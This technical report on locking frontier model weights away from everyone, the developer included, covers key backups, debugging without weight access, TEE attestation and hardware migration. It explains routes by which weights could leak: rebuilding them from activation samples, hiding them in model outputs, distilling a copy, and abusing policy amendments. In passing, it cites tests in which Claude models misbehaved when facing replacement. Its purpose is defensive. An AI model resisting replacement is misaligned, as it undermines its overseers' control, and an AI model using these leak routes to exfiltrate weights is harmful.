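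A larger quorum makes the key harder to steal but also makes the developer more likely to lose it. Suppose there are five holders and each has an independent 5% chance of being unable to produce a share when disaster strikes. If all five have to take part, the recovery fails 23% of the time, because one missing share is enough to stop it. With a quorum of three, it fails only when at least three shares are missing, which happens about 0.12% of the time. With a quorum of two, it fails about 0.003% of the time.

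Live copies at other sites avoid this trade-off because people never handle the key. AWS rents out whole HSMs through CloudHSM, and an AWS guide shows how to clone a group of them into another region. The administrator copies a backup to that region and creates a new group from it. Both groups then contain the same masking key, which nobody can export and which is used only to transfer other keys between HSMs. Even a key marked as non-exportable can be copied to the new region, because it is encrypted during the transfer. AWS has since replaced the client software that the guide uses.

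The clone also has the same users and passwords as the original, and an administrator has to manually copy each key created later. So an engineer who could decrypt weights in one region can also decrypt them in the other, and a government can still order the administrator to act. KMS multi-Region keys have a similar gap. They are live copies of one key in several regions, but each copy has its own access policy, so a strict policy on one gives no protection if someone can loosen the policy on another.

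Closing these gaps requires a key vault whose software and policy nobody can change, which makes the hardware much harder to replace. The vaults would also need a rule about which devices may join them. As with replacement training machines, a rule that relied only on software attestation would admit a genuine device in a government building. The rule might therefore also have to limit where the device is or require the approval of an existing site, and both are difficult to verify remotely.

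Live copies also spread mistakes. Azure automatically replicates changes to keys and permissions, so an error made in one region soon reaches the other. To protect against accidents, Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, and with purge protection on, not even Microsoft can shorten that period. The delay would also stop a developer that planned to respond to an order by destroying the key at once.

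A quorum protects against an order only if outsiders hold some of the shares. A developer might issue five shares with a quorum of three, keep two, and give the others to a bank, a university and a law firm in three different countries. The developer's staff would then be one share short of a quorum, even if they all cooperated. The outsiders can reach a quorum without the developer, but they have no copy of the encrypted weights, so the key would be of little use to them unless they also stole the files.

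The weakness is that a developer obeying an order would make the same request as a developer whose data centre had burned down. The outsider in another country might not be bound by the order, but he also might not know about it, particularly if the developer's staff had to keep it secret. A careful outsider would ask for evidence of the disaster, and a fire is easy to confirm, but a failed HSM is much harder. The cluster also stands idle while the outsider investigates.

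The outsiders' shares could instead be stored in hardware that releases them only to an attested HSM running approved software. A false disaster would then produce only another locked device, and the government would gain nothing it could read. The hardware would protect the key from the developer, and the outsiders would only decide when a replacement may start, as an additional control.

Keeping no backup of the key is the simplest choice, and the only one in which nobody can be ordered to hand over a backup. But if the site is lost, every checkpoint and finished model that depends on the key becomes unrecoverable, even if copies of the encrypted files are stored elsewhere.

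### The chance of losing every copy

Suppose a developer keeps its root key at n sites, and each has a probability q of failing for good in any year. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all of them in the same year is qⁿ. Some events hit every site at once, however, such as a bad software update or a mistaken deletion that outlasts its waiting period. Let c be the yearly probability of such a shared cause. The total is then approximately:

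P = qⁿ + c

The expected loss per year is P times the cost of retraining the model. No published data give q or c for a key vault of this kind, so the calculation below uses an assumed value of 0.1% for c and two assumed values for q. It also assumes that retraining costs $500 million, about six times RAND's figure for GPT-4.

| Sites | P if q = 1% | Expected loss per year | P if q = 5% | Expected loss per year |
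|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | $5.5 million | 5.1% | $25.5 million |
| 2 | 0.11% | $550,000 | 0.35% | $1.75 million |
| 3 | 0.1001% | $500,500 | 0.1125% | $562,500 |
| 4 | 0.100001% | $500,005 | 0.1006% | $503,125 |

With q at 1%, the second site saves almost $5 million a year, the third about $50,000, and the fourth about $500. Once there are two sites, nearly all the remaining risk is c, which more sites of the same kind don't reduce. If q is 5%, a third site is worth having.

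The formula somewhat overstates the risk from independent failures, since a developer would replace a lost site within the year. If replacement took a month, a two-site developer would lose both only if the second failed within that month. The probability would be about 2q × q/12, or 0.0017% with q at 1%, instead of 0.01%. Bahrain's two zones failed about a month apart, and the customers who used that month to move out kept their data. However, fast replacement requires a procedure for enrolling new HSMs, and whoever issued an order would try to exploit the same procedure.

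The strikes also show why c deserves more attention than q. If each of the three Emirati zones had independently had a 1% chance of going down in a year, two or more would have gone down in the same year about once in 3,400 years, but one attack did this in a day. One event isn't enough to estimate c, but its cause is informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts American military workloads there. A data centre on another continent would have been out of range, but it would have had the same owner, and an attacker with a longer range could have chosen it for the same reason.

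Developers can lower c, but some of the methods create new access paths. Buying HSMs from two manufacturers protects against a fault in one firm's firmware, but either firm could then be ordered to sign firmware that leaks the key. Spreading sites across more countries protects against war but exposes the hardware to more governments. Updating one site at a time adds little risk of a leak. The same is true of keeping a spare HSM switched off, as AWS does, so that a bad command can't reach it.

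The same numbers give a rough cost of not letting staff hold key shares. Shares held by staff would let the developer recover from most shared causes of failure, because a faulty update doesn't affect a USB drive in a safe. They are therefore worth up to c times the cost of retraining, or about $500,000 a year here. That is much less than the $15 million of repeated work that Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated for hardware failures in one Llama 3 run. If c were 1%, the shares would be worth up to $5 million a year.

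A developer might reasonably pay far more than that. The average spreads the loss from a very rare disaster over many years, but the company would bear it all at once, including months without its best model while competitors kept selling theirs. A firm that depends on one model could fail before it finished retraining. But losing the key often doesn't mean losing the model. While a training run or a public service is still up, its machines hold readable weights in protected memory and could write a new checkpoint under a new key. Approved software would need this function from the start, and it would have to accept only keys held in attested vaults, or it would become a convenient way to export the weights. The developer would then lose the model only if the keys and every running copy disappeared together. One fire could destroy both if a training run is at a single site, so that run still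 needs a checkpoint and a copy of its key somewhere else.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

If a retired model's stored weights are lost, there are no running copies to recover them from. Yet Anthropic promised in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. Its reasons include research on old models, users' attachment to them, the possibility that the models' own welfare matters, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

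Anthropic calls the promise a small and low-cost first step. Storage is cheap, but running old models costs much more, because the expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users as an exception, without committing to do the same for others. For most models, keeping the promise will mean storing an encrypted file and its key.

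The announcement doesn't say how Anthropic will protect those keys, but they have to outlast any device that holds them. Over 30 years, a key kept at one site, with the assumed yearly risk of 1.1%, has a 28% chance of being lost. A key kept at two sites, with a yearly risk of 0.11%, has a 3% chance. If all the retired models depended on one root key, losing it would mean losing all of them. A separate key for each model, with separate backups, would limit the damage.

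Separate keys also let a developer treat models differently. A government is most likely to want a current model, and because that model has many running copies, the developer can most easily do without key shares held by staff. An old model is less valuable to a thief or a state, and it exists only as a backup. A developer could reasonably let a quorum of staff restore old models while giving no person access to the keys for current ones.

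However, the case for the weaker protection depends on how dangerous the old model is, not on its age. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon when it was new can still do so after its successor appears. And if the government ordered staff to hand over their shares of the key to last year's model, it would get a complete set of weights from which it could continue training.

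## Debugging a run that goes wrong

A developer will have to debug even if it never loses its root key. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, about one interruption in eight probably needed an engineer's judgement, and models serving the public also develop faults. Engineers work fastest when they can inspect everything on the machine, but if it holds readable weights, that access also lets them copy the weights. A no-access design therefore has to give engineers the diagnostic information they need without exposing the weights.

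### What engineers look at

Engineers usually start with the loss, the model's average error on the current batch of training data. A sudden jump shows when something went wrong but not where. Gradient norms help locate the problem. A norm is the overall size of a gradient, and the software can record one for each tensor (a block of weights that the model uses together). If the norms in one layer grow for several steps before the loss jumps, engineers suspect that layer or an unusual batch of data that disrupted it.

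Neither record helps much when a run hangs or slows down, so engineers use the communication traces that Meta also uses in restarts. To find the cause of a slowdown, Salpekar and colleagues add up the time each GPU spends in exchanges with the others. The GPU with the lowest total is usually the one slowing the run, because it joins last and so waits least.

If the fault lies in the model's arithmetic, engineers may sample activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. They can run the same text through two versions of the software and find the first layer where the results differ. A full tensor dump copies the weights, the gradients or the optimizer's averages out of memory, so engineers can see which numbers are wrong. An interactive shell, a command line on the machine itself, lets an engineer run any program and try out a fix, so it is the natural choice for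 a fault that nobody understands yet.

The sizes in this table are rough estimates based on a step every 20 seconds, 10,000 tensors, and activations of 10,000 numbers per token (a word or part of a word).

| What engineers look at | Size | Faults it finds | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 17 KB a day | Any fault that makes the model worse, without its location | Almost nothing |
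| Gradient norms | 170 MB a day | Instability in a particular layer | Almost nothing |
| Communication traces | Up to 32 GB for one snapshot of 32,000 GPUs | Hangs and slow machines | How the developer divides the model among GPUs |
| Activation samples | 20 MB per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens | Wrong arithmetic in one operation, odd behaviour on one input | The weights, given enough samples |
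| Full tensor dump | 24 TB for a whole checkpoint | Corrupted weights, machines that disagree | The weights |
| Interactive shell | No limit | Faults that nobody foresaw | The weights and any keys in memory |

Activations look harmless, but they can give the weights away. Much of a model consists of matrices that multiply an input x to produce an output y = Wx. An engineer can record enough independent inputs to fill a square matrix X, collect the matching outputs in a matrix Y, and solve for the weights:

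W = Y × X⁻¹

Recovering the 100 million weights in a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix takes 10,000 samples, or 200 million recorded numbers. This is slower than copying them directly, but a rule that forbids weight dumps and allows unlimited activation samples would not protect the weights.

The traces are bulky only because tens of thousands of GPUs each keep one. Meta's tool analyses them all in under five seconds, even for a 32,000-GPU job. If the tool ran inside the protected machines, only the name of the suspect server would have to leave them.

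### How Meta traced its numerical faults

Numerical faults are the hardest for a no-access design, because the evidence is in the weights. They caused 37 of the interruptions in Meta's run. Some produced a NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as dividing zero by zero). In others, the hardware computed a wrong value without raising an error (silent data corruption), and the team found out only when the model did badly in evaluations.

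The team traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, an average of about five per server. The investigations took several hours to several days. A NaN is hard to trace because any sum that includes one is also NaN, so it spreads to the other replicas at the next exchange of gradients and soon fills most of the model. By then, the machine that produced it looks no different from the rest.

Silent corruption can damage one part of a model without spreading. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in one layer and belonged to one expert, a part of the model that processes only some of the inputs. The engineers used the parameters' position in the model to find the server that held them, then used diagnostic tools to identify the faulty machine.

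A search like this has to read every weight, since the damage could be anywhere. At four bytes per weight, that is 8 terabytes. The result is only about 350 bytes, with 256 for the 32 old and 32 new values and about a hundred for the layer, expert, position and server name. The engineers needed only the server name to remove the machine.

A program could do this search with nobody watching:

1. It reads the current weights and the last good checkpoint inside the protected machines.
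2. It lists every weight that has changed by more than a fixed limit.
3. It looks up which server held those weights.
4. It outputs the server's name and the number of weights affected.

The Adam optimizer's update rule gives a sensible limit on how far a weight should move. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so a single step rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight can move by roughly 0.01 in 100 steps, and Meta's 32 parameters moved a billion times further than that.

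The same rule hides other errors. If a faulty chip corrupts a gradient instead of a weight, Adam shrinks the huge value to a step of ordinary size, and the weights pass the test. But the corrupted gradient leaves a very large number in the running average of squares, so the program should check the averages as well.

Salpekar and colleagues also look for bad servers directly by making training deterministic on a single server. They use the same data at each step of every run and force every operation to give the same output for the same input. This means switching off some fast methods for attention (the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another) and automatic algorithm selection in NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. Ordinary training uses the faster versions, which may add numbers in a varying order, and changing the order changes how the computer rounds the result.

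After a fixed number of steps, every healthy server should hold the same checkpoint. The team compares checkpoints from the same GPU positions in different runs, and any server whose result differs from the rest is suspect.

Since healthy results match exactly, a program can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the checkpoints rather than the full checkpoints. At 32 bytes for each GPU, the fingerprints from 32,000 GPUs come to about 1 megabyte. Engineers can also test a server using public weights instead of the secret model, with full access to everything on the server, because a faulty chip will often miscalculate with any model that uses the same operations. But the test can miss chips that fail only occasionally, and it won't detect a fault that arises only in the fast methods if those methods are off.

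### Crash dumps and logs

Diagnostic data can leak weights even if nobody intends it. When a program fails, the system can save a crash dump, which is a copy of the program's memory. In Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, a full copy of the model is spread over 1,024 servers, so each server would hold about 2 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model. If a failure stops the whole job and every server writes a dump to shared storage, that storage then holds a complete copy of the model, which the access rules for checkpoints don't cover.

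A dump can also contain a key. The best-known example is uncertain, though many people still cite it as fact. In May and June 2023, a hacking group operating from China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The group read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) reported that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a timing error had let the key into the crash dump. It also reported that software meant to detect the key had missed it, and that staff had then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account.

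Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024, saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It said the timing error affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. It also said that the rules of the time did not prohibit moving dumps out, but that doing so was not standard practice. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel that reviewed the intrusion, found that Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the hackers got the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post publicly until four months later.

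So Storm-0558 does not prove that a crash dump leaked a key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still close to its original account: key material left the signing environment through operational errors, and the hackers then found it in a debugging environment. The company now prohibits staff from taking dumps out of production. According to the board's report, the theft did so much damage because the key dated from 2016 and Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage. A developer that kept one wrapping key for years for fear of breaking its restarts would run the same risk.

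Logs leak more slowly and attract less attention. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes a cloud service that Apple's own staff cannot look into, gives two examples. A new version of a service might add routine logging that captures sensitive data, and a machine that distributes traffic might log thousands of users' requests in full while engineers troubleshoot it. The equivalent in a training system would be an error message that prints the tensor that caused the error. Engineers add such messages because they are useful, and many more people can usually read the logs than can read the weights.

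### Debug modes in trusted hardware

A TEE blocks most of these leaks by switching off the usual debugging tools, but manufacturers provide ways to switch them back on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is computing. This mode also disables JTAG, a hardware connection that engineers use to inspect chips. Because developers need the counters to make their code fast, NVIDIA offers a second mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encrypted data paths but turns the counters back on.

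The white paper makes this sound like a small exception, but a post on NVIDIA's developer site describes the same mode as having "security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Acting on the second is safer, so no machine in that mode should ever receive real weights.

The hardware lets the key service enforce such a rule. In Intel's design, an operator has to authorise debugging when the protected virtual machine is created, and the setting appears in its attestation report. The key service has to check this setting as well as the measurement, because a correct program running with debugging on is still open to inspection. AWS says that debug mode in its small isolated enclaves replaces the measurements in the attestation document with zeroes. A key service that compares measurements will reject such an enclave.

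This means engineers can't switch on debugging after something has gone wrong in a protected run. They would have to restart it in debug mode, and the key service would then refuse to release the checkpoint. Kirill Shutemov, a Linux developer, describes one such difficulty in a patch. If the operating system inside one of Intel's protected machines touches memory it has not yet accepted, the hardware stops the machine and leaves no trace of what happened. His patch relaxes the check in debug machines, where engineers then get a record of the failing code.

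Attestation has to cover the settings as well as the program. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An attacker could therefore change those files without changing the fingerprint that users' phones check. If such files set the amount of logging, an engineer could make an approved program log much more, and attestation would not reveal it.

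Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes a twelve-week audit that found 28 issues, eight of them severe. One issue, which the auditors rated low, was that the software on users' devices could log sensitive data about the AI's work. Meta's engineers had a large budget and set out to build a system that nobody could look into, but they still left several ways in. The auditors found these before attackers are known to have done so, which supports outside review and shows how much a first version can miss.

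### Running servers without a shell

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-documented large service whose operators cannot get into the servers. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device to process itself. The servers have no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging, and nobody can turn on developer mode. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a server, and several independent layers of review check them for user data.

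Apple rejected the usual compromise, an emergency shell with strict access rules, because it is very hard to limit what an administrator does in one. An administrator backing up a failing server during an outage, for example, might copy users' data by accident. Apple's servers therefore accept only code that Apple has signed, and that code cannot change while the server runs. Apple publishes its software images so that outside researchers can check this, and users' devices send data only to servers whose software is on a public list.

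Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes the system's extension to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs with Intel processors. Apple kept the ban on privileged access and added a few protections. Attestation for components that could leak user data must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, and encryption keys stay in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview. The extension makes the system more relevant to AI developers, who also use NVIDIA GPUs, because Apple had designed the original around its own chips.

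Still, Apple has an easier job than a developer that wants to hide weights from itself. Private Cloud Compute protects users' requests, and each server deletes a request after answering it. If something goes wrong, Apple can restart the server. The encryption key for the server's working disk changes at every restart, so any data left there becomes unreadable. A developer can't discard a training run's weights this way. Corrupted weights are still corrupted after a restart, and someone or something has to examine them.

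Apple's promises are also about user data, and Apple doesn't claim to hide the model from itself. Its engineers could debug the same model on an ordinary server, using a shell and invented requests. A developer with no access to its own weights would have no second copy to debug this way.

Training software would also need changes. Apple's servers cannot create new machine code while running, but Meta's training software compiles code for its GPUs during the first step after a restart. A training system built on Apple's rules would have to compile everything beforehand or treat the compiler as part of the approved program. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review based on Apple's 2024 announcement, argues that Apple's deletion guarantee probably could not hold for training, because a model's weights retain some of its training data.

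Trail of Bits also thought the restricted logs might make the service less reliable. Apple's staff might not notice if users' requests drifted away from the kind of data the model trained on, since the metrics that leave the servers seem to help the people who run the servers rather than those who study the model. A training team faces a harder version of this problem, because it often learns which measurements it needs only after the run has gone wrong.

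### A limit on output

Apple controls the kind of data that leaves a server. A developer can also control the amount. Weights are very large and diagnoses are usually small, so a daily limit on outgoing data would barely affect an honest engineer but would slow a copy to a crawl. The calculation is simply:

days to copy the model = size of the model / daily limit

At 1 GB a day, the 2-terabyte model would take 2,000 days to transfer, about five and a half years. A thief or an official could halve that time by compressing the weights to half a byte each, which engineers routinely do with a modest loss of quality.

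| Daily limit | 2 TB (one byte per weight) | 1 TB (half a byte per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 548 years | 274 years |
| 1 GB | 2,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 10 days |

One gigabyte could easily hold a day's losses and gradient norms, or the results of many searches like Meta's. It could not hold one full set of communication traces from 32,000 GPUs, so the analysis of those traces has to run inside.

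The limit protects only against bulk copying. One gigabyte can hold about 31 million data keys, enough to decrypt many checkpoints, and staff can freely copy the encrypted files. A single leaked crash dump containing the right keys would defeat the limit. Diagnostic programs must therefore run where no keys are in memory. For instance, a separate protected machine could decrypt the checkpoint and pass on the weights, much as Apple keeps its keys apart.

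The limit must also apply to the whole cluster. If each of 12,500 servers could send out 1 GB a day, together they could send 12.5 terabytes a day, enough to copy out the whole model in about four hours. All outgoing data would have to pass through a single gate that counts it. The count must also survive restarts, or staff under orders could reset it by restarting the gate.

The limit on outgoing data becomes much less useful once the model is serving the public. If users receive 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, that is 400 GB a day, and a program that hid the weights in its replies could send them all out in five days. Protection would then depend on the approved software not doing this. During training there are no users, so a tight limit can apply to all outgoing data.

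An engineer who could run any program inside might also train a smaller imitation of the model there and export that instead. An imitation with 100 billion weights, at half a byte each, is 50 GB, which would take 50 days to export at the limit of 1 GB a day. So the developer should combine the limit with a fixed set of diagnostic programs and require approval before any new program can access the weights. Emergency procedures also have to limit the power of whoever gives that approval.

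### Faults that escape

Fixed programs would find most of the faults described so far by reporting losses and norms, analysing the traces, searching for weights that moved too far, and comparing fingerprints. Small errors are harder to find, because a limit on changes will not catch a faulty chip that gives a weight a wrong value of ordinary size. If the operations are deterministic, a program could instead repeat a sample of training steps on a second server and compare the results bit by bit. Repeating one step in a hundred adds about 1% to the computing, but it could miss a rare error in the other 99.

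Faults that nobody anticipated are the larger gap. A fixed program measures only what its developers thought of, whereas an engineer at a shell can test a suspicion and move on to another within minutes. To make up for this, an AI company could give engineers a small model with public or random weights that runs the same code. They could open a shell on it, dump its tensors and use every debugging tool, since its weights would not be worth stealing.

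Many software bugs would appear in a stand-in model, but Anthropic had one that probably would not have. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

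The third was in a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip. To choose a model's next word, the software running the model first selects the most probable candidates. Anthropic's software on Google's TPU chips used an approximate method for this step to save time. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden the fault from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround in August.

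The bug's behavior changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, although it believed the model might have been affected.

A small stand-in model might not have reproduced the bug, because its batch sizes and configuration are different. A TEE's debug mode also changes the conditions and might have hidden it. A better stand-in would be a full-size model with random weights, running on the same chips with the same compiler. It would have the right shapes, so faults that depend on shape or scale should appear. But its probabilities would look nothing like a trained model's, so a fault that depends on the values could still go unnoticed.

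Full-size tests are also expensive. At the cloud prices that Bhardwaj and colleagues used for Llama 3, an hour on 16,384 GPUs costs about $145,000. A developer could afford this to investigate a serious fault, but not every suspected one.

A stand-in also has to match the failing system in details that its builders may overlook. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, covered an April 2026 Anthropic postmortem on three faults in the product built around the company's models. Internal tests and employees' daily use missed all three because the employees were running a different setup from the customers.

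Anthropic says in its postmortem that limits on access slowed its debugging in 2025. Its privacy controls restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, especially if the user has not reported them, and this kept engineers from the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. But Anthropic lists several other causes and calls its reliance on noisy evaluations more fundamental. It also failed at first to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine change in how it distributed requests. It does not estimate how much of the delay the privacy controls caused.

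The missing evidence was users' conversations, and the postmortem describes no point at which reading the weights would have helped. All three faults were in the software and settings around the model. Anthropic fixed them by correcting the routing or withdrawing the change, and it withdrew the compiler-related change for Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the fault on that model. A developer that cannot look inside its model can also withdraw a change, since returning to a working version doesn't require knowing why the new one failed.

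A training team can do something similar by returning to a checkpoint from before the trouble, replacing the suspect servers and training again. A lost day on 16,384 GPUs would cost about $3.5 million at the same prices. That is expensive, but the developer can pay it without giving anyone access to the weights. If the fault comes back on different servers with older code, the cause is probably in the data or the training method. The team would then need measurements that its approved programs don't provide.

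## Moving weights to new hardware

Even a training run that never fails eventually has to move to new machines. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, now lasts three to five years, down from five or six. At that pace, a developer that promised to keep a model's weights for 30 years would have to move them six to ten times.

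Developers move current models sooner, because newer chips run them faster or more cheaply. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled a chip for running models that had gone from concept to finished design in nine months, according to AI Central's newsletter *Held At The Door*. OpenAI also planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on hardware from Cerebras, another chipmaker. A developer writing security rules a year earlier could not have named OpenAI's chip, because it did not exist.

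Copying the encrypted files to a new machine requires no special access. To use the weights, the machine also needs the data key and software that can compute with them. Someone has to have approved both the machine and the software.

### What changes in each move

How much needs approval depends on how different the new machine is.

| What changes | Identical machine | Next generation from the same maker | Another maker's chip |
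|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A new key in each chip | A new key in each chip, and a new model of chip | A new key, under a different certificate system |
| Attestation root | Same | Usually the same company's | A different company's |
| Number format | Same | Old formats usually work, but new ones may be faster | Often different |
| Split of the weights across chips | Same | Usually changes, because each chip has more memory | Changes |
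| Compiled code | Same | New firmware and driver, and usually recompiled model code | Largely rewritten |

The attestation root is the manufacturer's key at the top of the chain of certificates that a checker follows. *Blindfold* (2022), a design for hiding websites' private keys, describes how this works on Intel processors. A helper program on each processor creates a key for signing attestation reports, and a second key, specific to that processor, certifies the first. Intel certifies the second key, so each new Intel processor has its own keys, but its chain still ends at Intel's root. An NVIDIA GPU's chain ends at NVIDIA's root, so a checker that trusts only Intel's root can't verify it.

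A root of trust can also disappear. *Blindfold* mentions an older Intel attestation method that relied on a verification service only Intel could run. Intel closed that service in 2025, so a policy that still requires verification by that service would now reject even a machine identical to the old one.

The way a model's weights are split across GPUs changes between generations because memory per GPU changes. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB each, but only 11 of the newer B200s, which have 192 GB. With eight GPUs to a server, that means 32 H100s or 16 B200s, so each B200 has to hold two of the H100 slices.

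### A handover between two protected machines

Suppose a protected machine, A, holds the data key for a model, and the developer wants to replace it with a new one, B. The two can complete the handover without anyone seeing the key:

1. A sends B a random number, and B creates a fresh pair of keys.
2. B's hardware signs a report containing the measurement of its software, its settings, A's random number and a fingerprint of B's public key.
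3. A follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root. It then compares the report with its stored policy, which lists the accepted roots and measurements, the oldest acceptable firmware, and perhaps the identities of permitted chips. The policy also requires debugging to be off.
4. A sends B a report of its own, and B checks it in the same way.
5. A encrypts the data key with B's public key and sends it.
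6. B decrypts the data key, uses it to open the stored checkpoint, checks the checkpoint's tag, seals the key to its own chip and sends A a signed confirmation.
7. A erases its copy of the key or keeps it as a backup.

The fingerprint in the report stops the host, which relays the messages, from substituting its own public key and receiving the data key. *Blindfold* explains that Intel's reports have a field for this purpose, and that two protected programs can set up a secure channel by each placing a temporary public key in that field. The random number prevents an engineer from replaying an old report from a machine that attackers have since broken into. B also checks A because otherwise someone could give B the key to a false set of weights.

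A erases its key only after B confirms, because otherwise one lost message could destroy the model. If the confirmation is lost, both machines hold the key, which is the safer error because both run approved software.

The handover moves only a few kilobytes, because the 2 terabytes of weights stay encrypted in storage until B loads them. An HSM or key vault could pass its keys to a replacement in much the same way.

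*SafeKeeper* (2017), a system that protects website passwords with a key held inside a TEE, keeps a record of every machine that holds the key. A backup program accepts the key only if all the current holders have signed matching lists that include the program, so nobody can secretly create an extra copy. A broken machine can't sign a new list, which would block every later change. To prevent this, the operator can show the other machines proof that the broken one has been revoked, and they remove it from their lists.

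That exception needs care with model weights. An operator under orders might obtain such a proof for a machine that still works, and that machine would keep its key after the other machines had removed it. The approved software would still not release the weights, but specialists could attack the chip in a laboratory with no time limit.

### A policy older than the chip

The protocol works well for an identical machine, because A's policy can list its exact measurement. A next-generation chip has new firmware and a new driver, so its measurement isn't in the policy and A correctly withholds the key. To make the move, someone must be able to amend the policy, and anyone who can add the new chip's software could also add a program that exports the weights.

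A developer could decide that nobody may ever amend the policy. The model would then stay on the chips that existed when training began, and its life would depend on the supply of working machines. Suppose that ten machines hold the key, that each has a 10% chance of failing permanently in any year, and that the developer doesn't replace them. The chance of losing all ten within t years is:

(1 − 0.9ᵗ)¹⁰

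The chance that all ten have failed is 1.4% after 10 years, 27% after 20 and 65% after 30. The failure rate is only an assumption, and a shared fault could destroy all ten much sooner. But a commercial model rarely needs to last ten years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, less than two years later. For a model that short-lived, a frozen policy looks practical.

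Keeping weights on their original hardware would be expensive, because competitors would move to cheaper hardware while the developer kept running its model on old chips. Developers also often train a new model from the weights of an earlier one. If those weights could not be moved, developers would have to do this training on the old chips too, or start again from random weights.

Another option is a more general rule, such as accepting any chip that NVIDIA certifies if its firmware is recent enough. New generations would then qualify automatically, but NVIDIA would decide what counted as a genuine chip, and a government could order NVIDIA to certify a false one. The rule also covers only the hardware. Nobody can predict the measurement of software before it is written, so a general rule for software has to accept whatever a particular person or company signs.

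Apple publicly made an amendment of this kind when it extended Private Cloud Compute from its own chips to hardware in Google's data centres. It could do this because it decides which software its customers' devices trust. To make misuse visible, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. Such a ledger would expose a machine that an engineer had added secretly, but it would not stop the developer from openly adding one under an order. A delay before each amendment took effect might give courts or journalists time to react, though only if the developer could disclose the order.

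Outsiders could also be required to approve each amendment. Their job would be harder than that of the outsiders who hold shares of a backup key, because they would have to judge whether a new chip and its software were safe, not just whether a data centre had burned down.

### Converting a 2-terabyte model

A chip from another maker may not be able to use the stored weights even after it receives the data key. The developer then has to rearrange the weights and often change their values.

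A model of 2 trillion one-byte weights might consist of about 30,000 matrices, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, stored on 32 GPUs that each hold a slice of 256 columns from every matrix. If the new hardware has 64 chips with 48 GB each and works best with blocks of 1,024 rows by 1,024 columns, each new block needs data from four old slices, and each old slice supplies data to eight new blocks.

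The numbers have to change too. Assume that the old GPUs use an eight-bit floating-point format, which represents small weights finely and large ones coarsely, and that the new chip computes with whole numbers from −127 to 127. The usual conversion divides every weight in a block by a common scale and rounds the result. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9375, then:

scale = 0.9375 / 127 = 0.00738

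With a scale of 0.00738, a weight of 0.15625 becomes 0.15625 / 0.00738 = 21.17, which rounds to 21. When the new chip multiplies 21 by the scale, it gets 0.1550, an error of 0.8%. A weight of 0.00195 becomes 0.26, which rounds to zero, so its value is lost in the new model.

A program running inside a protected machine could convert the whole model as follows:

1. It proves its measurement to the key service and receives the data keys for the 32 old files.
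2. It reads and decrypts the 32 slices of one matrix and checks that nobody has changed the files.
3. It joins the slices and cuts the matrix into 64 blocks.
4. It finds the largest weight in each block, calculates the scale, and divides and rounds every weight.
5. It encrypts the new blocks under a new data key, which the key service will release only to the new chips.
6. It repeats this for the other matrices.

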